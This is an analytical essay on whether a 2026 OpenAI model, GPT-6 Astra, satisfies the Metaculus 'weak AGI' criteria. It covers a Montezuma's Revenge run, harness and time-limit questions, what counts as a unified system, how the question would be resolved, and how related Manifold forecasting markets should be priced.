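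The requirement covers all 24 rooms, and Astra may never have entered some of the optional ones. Someone defending the run could point to the words "be able to" in the criterion and argue that a system that survives the compulsory rooms of three levels could probably survive the optional rooms of one if asked. That seems right, although it is still a guess.

### Do pauses break the time limit?

The pauses look like the most obvious violation, since the Atari 2600 has no pause button and no human player can stop the game before every jump to think for a minute. If "real-time play" means the system must keep up with the game, Astra's run fails.

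The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit is measured in game time. When the question opened in 2020, people expected reinforcement-learning programs to attempt this test, and those programs play many copies of a game at once, far faster than a person could. "The equivalent of less than 100 hours" makes sense as a way to convert that play into ordinary game time. If the limit is measured in game time for a program that runs the game at a hundred times normal speed, it should be measured the same way for a model that runs it at a tenth of normal speed.

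Research practice also supports this reading. In the standard Atari emulator, the game advances only when the program submits its next action. DQN and Go-Explore both played this way, and hardly anyone thought it invalidated their results, though both chose their actions quickly. The clause probably limits how much experience a system may have, but not how long it may take to choose each action.

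The choice might not matter much in practice. In another 2026 experiment, Astra took almost 24 hours to get through roughly two hours of the puzzle game Portal, according to the technology site tbreak. At that ratio, 100 hours would allow a little over eight hours of play, which is a lot for a game with three short levels. If all of Krug's experiment, including failed attempts, took less than 100 hours, it meets the limit on total time whichever clock Metaculus uses. Someone who thinks "real-time" rules out pauses altogether would still object.

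### What Astra may have known beforehand

Montezuma's Revenge is forty years old, and people have published maps, walkthroughs and many research papers about it. Web training data probably includes some of these, so a model trained on it might be able to locate the first key before receiving any frames from the game. The requirement, however, is that the system "learn" the game.

The text doesn't forbid this. The SAT clause once explicitly limited training data, so the question's author had thought about contamination (test material in the training data), but he put no such limit on the game. A person who reads a walkthrough and then practises for 20 hours has still learned to play. Reading also leaves the harder part, carrying out the moves, still to be done. GPT-4o, for example, named the right goal but scored no points.

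If OpenAI had trained Astra on Montezuma's Revenge by reinforcement learning, however, those hours of play would surely count towards the 100-hour limit and could exceed it many times over. Only OpenAI could say whether this happened, since an outsider couldn't tell from watching Krug's run. This part of the requirement is therefore about as hard to check as the old SAT limit was.

There is some indirect evidence that Astra doesn't need such practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, so published walkthroughs are little help. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the benchmark's levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It turned what it saw into short logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. The games are puzzles and don't test whether a model can time a jump over a rolling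 skull, but the results make it more believable that Astra could work out a new game's layout and rules within a few hours of play.

### What the harness supplied

"Just visual inputs and standard controls" restricts the harness as much as the model. Screenshots clearly count as visual inputs, and joystick directions and fire-button presses as standard controls. If a harness also reads Joe's position from the emulator's memory and passes it on as numbers, the system is using more than visual input. Letting the model save before a jump and reload after a death adds a control that the console never had. Krug's run would need to avoid both, and a viewer can't tell whether it did from footage of the game alone.

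Notes are harder to classify. A harness that stores what the model writes down gives it no information beyond what it saw on the screen, and a person may keep a notebook, so it would be odd to disqualify a system for this. But memory can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with a harness that lets the model carry forward notes of its choosing, and at 99.9% with one that preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. So a model might fail at Montezuma's Revenge because its harness is poor, and might succeed with a better one without cheating.

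The other games that Astra played in 2026 show how far such set-ups vary:

- **Portal.** A user called cozyblaze connected Astra to the full 3D game, without a walkthrough or scripted help, as Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports. Astra finished it, using 3,336 tool calls. The harness supplied screenshots but also the player's coordinates, and under the Metaculus wording the coordinates would probably disqualify an otherwise similar run.
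- **World of Warcraft.** Astra cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying, on a private server. It did this "blind", reading the server's network traffic and database files instead of the screen, according to Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*. However impressive that is, it would clearly fail a test of visual play.
- **Minecraft.** Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test, but the result doesn't look like a completed game. A monster blew it up, and it then spent several hours farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

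The Portal run is the closest parallel to Krug's, since both involve pauses and a full game from start to finish. It cost $571.18 in API fees, according to tbreak. For a similar sum, somebody could probably make a better attempt at Montezuma's Revenge by telling Astra to visit every room of level 1, giving it only screenshots and a joystick, and publishing the harness with a frame count and a log of rooms. People could still argue about the pauses and OpenAI's training data, but anyone could check the log instead of guessing which rooms went unvisited.

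## One unified system, a public announcement and a ruling

A full log of the rooms would settle whether one system passed one test. The same system would still have to pass the other three, and Metaculus would have to accept that it had. The question's text covers both steps in only a couple of paragraphs and leaves a lot unspecified.

### What "unified" requires

The criteria define an AI system as "a single unified software system". In Our World in Data's copy, the author says the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. He wants to exclude a program "cobbled together" from sub-systems that each specialise in one kind of task, and isn't really asking for introspection.

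A program could match the author's examples and still be what he wants to exclude. Suppose an engineer connects a chatbot to Go-Explore, the Atari program that found all 24 rooms in most of Carlson's runs. Go-Explore plays the game while the chatbot reads its log. When asked for a progress report, the chatbot can say that it has a key and has seen 11 rooms. This hybrid should still fail, because it is two specialised programs joined together and the author says he cares about the system being unified.

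A language model in a harness has a better case. The definition covers a software system, which can include the harness. Software that passes screenshots to a model and turns its answers into joystick moves would work for almost any Atari game, so it isn't specialised for Montezuma's Revenge. It would be specialised if somebody added a route-finder that knows the temple's map, or a routine that times the jump over the skull. By the same reasoning, the model could call a calculator, which is useful for many problems, but calling a trained Montezuma's Revenge player would raise the same problem as Go-Explore.

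Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model in different harnesses. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness, which seems only partly right. According to ARC Prize's description, the better harness let the model reuse its own earlier work but didn't supply the solution to any game. How the credit is divided hardly matters for the Metaculus question, as long as the same system plays the game, sits the exam and talks to the judges.

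Using different prompts for different tasks shouldn't be a problem either. GPT-4.5 won most of its Turing games only when its prompt gave it a slangy young persona, but the prompt didn't change the model. The same model could have taken an SAT under different instructions, just as a student talks differently to friends and examiners.

Separately tuned versions of a model are harder to defend as a unified system. A company could train one copy on casual conversation and another on Atari games, then sell both under one name. If neither copy could pass all four tests, adding software to send each request to the right copy would still leave a set of specialised sub-systems. Someone could reply that the copies share nearly all their training, and that a large model has specialised parts inside it anyway. The question's text sets no limit on how much two versions may differ. A cautious developer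 would avoid the argument by using one version for all four tests.

Older models' results therefore can't substitute for missing Astra results. Jones and Bergen ran their Turing tests on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Segersven and Henttonen ran theirs on ChatGPT 5.2, so Astra would need its own test.

### The dispute over GPT-4-era systems

In 2023 Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Some people then asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, since "sparks" of AGI sounded like more than "weak" AGI. The usual answer was that Metaculus users were forecasting when one system would pass four particular tests, not when weak AGI in any ordinary sense would arrive.

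Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes, calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He also notes that Metaculus's criteria are stricter than his own. GPT-4 could therefore be weak AGI by a sensible definition and still be far from resolving the question.

Traders who accepted the four tests disagreed about which ones remained. In the comments on Victor Li's market, the trader who thought only the Turing test and unification remained called the first "beyond trivial" and the second "somewhat subjective". That trader may have been counting specialised Atari programs, some of which had explored Montezuma's Revenge thoroughly. But if those programs count, unification is nearly the whole problem, because no chatbot of the time could play the game. The reply that the game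 was "not solved to this degree" was fair even about the specialised programs, given the 100-hour limit.

Not everyone agreed that the Turing test was trivial. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in May 2023 that it was the hardest of the four, because it is the only adversarial one. The questions on an SAT paper are fixed, while a judge can keep probing wherever an answer looks odd. Neither view has proved very accurate. Chatbots now fool ordinary judges, and the Atari game held out longer than the post implied, but there is still no result from the kind of expert panel on which the adversarial argument depends.

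In February 2026, Ethan Mollick revived the argument by counting every test except the Atari game as met, according to Blockchain.News. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he repeated the list on 10 March, citing a post by the researcher Stefan Schubert, and added that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. It is hard to tell from that account which points were Schubert's, but he may have supplied the one about the forecasts, since the list had appeared a month earlier without him.

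Mollick's comparison can only hold for forecasts made shortly before ChatGPT came out. The median was April 2028 in March 2026, but it had been 2036 in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

A bigger problem with the list is that a different model passed each test, and the question requires a single system to pass them all. Mollick could reply that new models usually keep the abilities of old ones, so GPT-4.5 could surely have done at least as well on the SAT as GPT-4. That argument is good for mathematics and Winograd problems but weaker for the Turing test, because companies train assistants to be useful, not to pass for human, so a newer model could easily be worse at it. GPT-4.5 is also now a poor candidate for passing the remaining tests, because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

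Mollick seems to have been joking as much as arguing. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, quotes him saying "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", presumably meaning that one of them could beat an Atari game from 1984 and resolve the question.

### Are forecasters predicting the criteria at all?

A critic of both Metaculus questions raised a more serious complaint in the 2024 arguments over Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts. The critic wrote that it was unclear whether people were forecasting the written criteria or their own idea of AGI, and also thought the criteria were a poor guide to anything important. All the tests are short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to do the long projects that make up most office work. A system might also automate most office work without resolving the question, because nobody had bothered to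 build a version that could pass for human.

Another participant replied that users of a leading forecasting site should read the criteria, and that going by a general feeling about AGI would be a sign of rot. This would make the charge damning if true, but doesn't rebut it.

The forecasts offer a little evidence that people distinguish between the two questions. Between early 2026 and June, the median for the harder question moved about two months earlier, while the median for question 3479 moved about two months later. If people were forecasting one vague idea of AGI, both dates would probably have moved in the same direction. But the movements are small and could be noise.

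The median for question 3479 fell by almost ten months at some point after June, but the fall doesn't show whether forecasters read the criteria or went by feeling. Someone who reads the criteria would have moved the date because of Joey Krug's run on Montezuma's Revenge, and someone who goes by feeling would have moved it because OpenAI's president had just announced the AGI era. Both happened in September 2026.

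### How Metaculus would reach a decision

In the copy that Our World in Data reproduces, the question can be resolved by a "direct demonstration" of a system achieving the criteria or by a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can satisfy them. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts, chosen by the author "in good faith", decide by majority vote.

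This wording doesn't require the developer to carry out the demonstration, so an outsider like Krug could do it. But the demonstration has to cover all the criteria, and Krug's run covers one at most. The text doesn't specify whether people could combine tests from separate occasions, such as a Turing test one month and the SAT another. Refusing to count such a combination would be harsh, provided that everyone used the same version of the model.

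The developer's statement is the much easier route. OpenAI has its own training records and could test Astra privately, then publish a paragraph saying that Astra meets all four requirements. "Credible" presumably means that readers have some reason to believe the paragraph, such as published scores or a video. It can't mean full proof, because then there would be no point in accepting a statement as an alternative to a demonstration.

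The vote gives the author a lot of influence, even before counting his choice of experts. Suppose each expert independently has a 60% chance of accepting a system. If the author accepts it, only one expert has to agree, so the chance of a majority is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If he rejects it, both experts have to accept it, so the chance is 0.6² = 36%. His vote alone changes the chance of acceptance by 48 percentage points. The experts' opinions would probably not be independent, since one person picks them both and they would look at the same evidence. The more often they agree with each other, the less the author's own vote matters.

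The text of the harder question, which a mirror market on Manifold copies, lists the committee's vote as a third way to resolve, alongside a demonstration and a developer's statement, "whichever comes first". That committee could apparently decide on its own initiative that a system qualifies, whereas on question 3479 the vote only settles an existing dispute. The difference is easy to miss because the wording is otherwise almost the same.

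The text doesn't specify who decides that a dispute exists, or how long the author has to call a vote. It also dates from before Metaculus removed the SAT limit, so the site may have edited the procedure too. The administrators already interpret the criteria, as they did when they said what sort of judges the Turing test needs, and they could well handle a dispute without a formal committee.

### Could Greg Brockman's remarks count?

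When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he thought people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model". Elsewhere he said more firmly, "For me personally, I do think we're there." This seems close to what the question requires, since a senior figure at the developer was talking about an existing system.

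Brockman's statement fails mainly because the question requires a statement that the system can satisfy "these criteria", and he was talking about AGI in general. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he specified no definition, test or threshold. Without any of these, nobody can tell from his remarks whether Astra would pass all four tests, which include fooling a Loebner judge and visiting every room of a temple.

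Brockman's confidence is also doubtful. "Might be about this model" is a guess about how future historians will see the period, and Bauschard (2026) reads it that way in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. Bauschard compares it to dating the smartphone era from a first phone that lacked most of what phones do now, and notes that OpenAI did not officially declare it had built AGI. "I do think we're there" is more direct, but Brockman offered it as a personal view.

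OpenAI's official announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't fix this. It leads with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A model that scores 98% on research-level mathematics can manage the SAT, so the announcement is good indirect evidence for that test, but much weaker evidence about an adversarial conversation or an Atari game.

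If anyone did put Brockman's remarks forward, they would be disputed, which would lead to a vote. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, challenged the AGI claim on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found Astra impressive but argued that success on ARC-AGI doesn't prove AGI and that nobody yet knew how robust Astra's abilities were. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at around the same time that "AGI has arrived", but his remark doesn't qualify because Nvidia didn't develop Astra.

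A statement could count without mentioning AGI. For example, OpenAI could write that Astra passes a Loebner-style Turing test, scores 90% on Winogrande and 600 on the SAT from page images, and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours.

### Where the question stands

There appears to be no ruling on Astra, and no sign that Metaculus has changed the criteria since September. The latest copy of the Metaculus question, probably from October 2026, lists it as open, with 682 comments. This isn't strong evidence, because the copy could be from July, before Astra, and even an October copy would miss a decision made in November.

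If the committee had to vote now on the public evidence alone, it should probably vote no. Nobody has published a list of the rooms Astra entered or a Turing test of Astra itself. Astra may well be able to do everything the criteria require, and a "no" would only mean that nobody had shown it yet. The author could accept Astra later, once somebody had run the missing tests.

### A system shown in September and accepted in February

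If Metaculus accepted a system late, the resolution date for question 3479 would still be the first date on which the system and its capabilities "are publicly described" in a talk, press release, paper or other public report, not the date of the ruling. The harder question has the same rule.

Imagine that a developer shows a system passing all four tests on 20 September 2026. People argue about it through the winter, and on 10 February 2027 the committee accepts it. Metaculus then resolves the question to 20 September 2026. Four Manifold markets with a deadline of 31 December 2026 could treat this sequence in different ways:

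| What the market is about | Outcome | When it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Metaculus will date weakly general AI to 2026 or earlier | YES | After the ruling on 10 February |
| Whether Metaculus will resolve the question by 31 December | NO | 1 January |
| Whether a system will meet the same criteria, as the market's creator applies them | Probably YES, but the creator may disagree with the committee | From 20 September |
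| Whether the creator thinks weak AGI exists by 31 December | Either | Whenever the creator decides |

The market on the achievement date is the hardest to settle. If its deadline has passed on 1 January and Metaculus has accepted nothing, a creator who immediately settles it NO could be wrong six weeks later. But there is no obvious point at which to stop waiting, because the Metaculus question can stay open until 2200, and in 2030 the committee could still accept a system from 2026. A creator who wants to pay people within a reasonable time has to announce a cut-off in advance and accept that a later ruling may contradict the market.

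These differences should affect prices even when traders agree about AI. Suppose they all think there is a 30% chance that Metaculus will eventually date the first system to 2026, and that in one in six of those cases Metaculus will rule before the end of the year. The achievement market should then trade at 30% and the ruling market at 30% ÷ 6 = 5%.

The ruling market should never be priced higher than the achievement market, because Metaculus can't accept a system by December unless someone has shown it by then. If the achievement market stood at 8% and the ruling market at 12%, a trader could buy YES on the achievement for Ṁ0.08 and NO on the ruling for Ṁ0.88. The pair would cost Ṁ0.96 and pay at least Ṁ1. It would pay Ṁ2 if the system was shown before the deadline and the ruling came after it.

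The market that resolves by its creator's judgement has no such link to the others. Its creator might have been convinced in September, or might think in March that the committee got it wrong. Under a rule like Li's, a system could even count without any demonstration. In the Manifold comments, a trader asked Li whether his market could resolve YES if experts thought a system would pass the Turing test but nobody had run the test. Li answered only that he would go by his own belief and the view of most experts.

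Other markets also settle by their creator's judgement, but only after Metaculus has resolved its question. One is the Manifold market on whether the harder question is too weak. A similar market about question 3479 would stay open throughout the dispute, and its creator would start judging the system in February, although its official date was in September.

The choice of date also affects forecasts that count from weak AGI. The median forecast on Metaculus is that the first superintelligent AI will come 28.1 months after weak AGI. That period ends in January 2029 if it starts when the system was first shown, or in June if it starts at the ruling.
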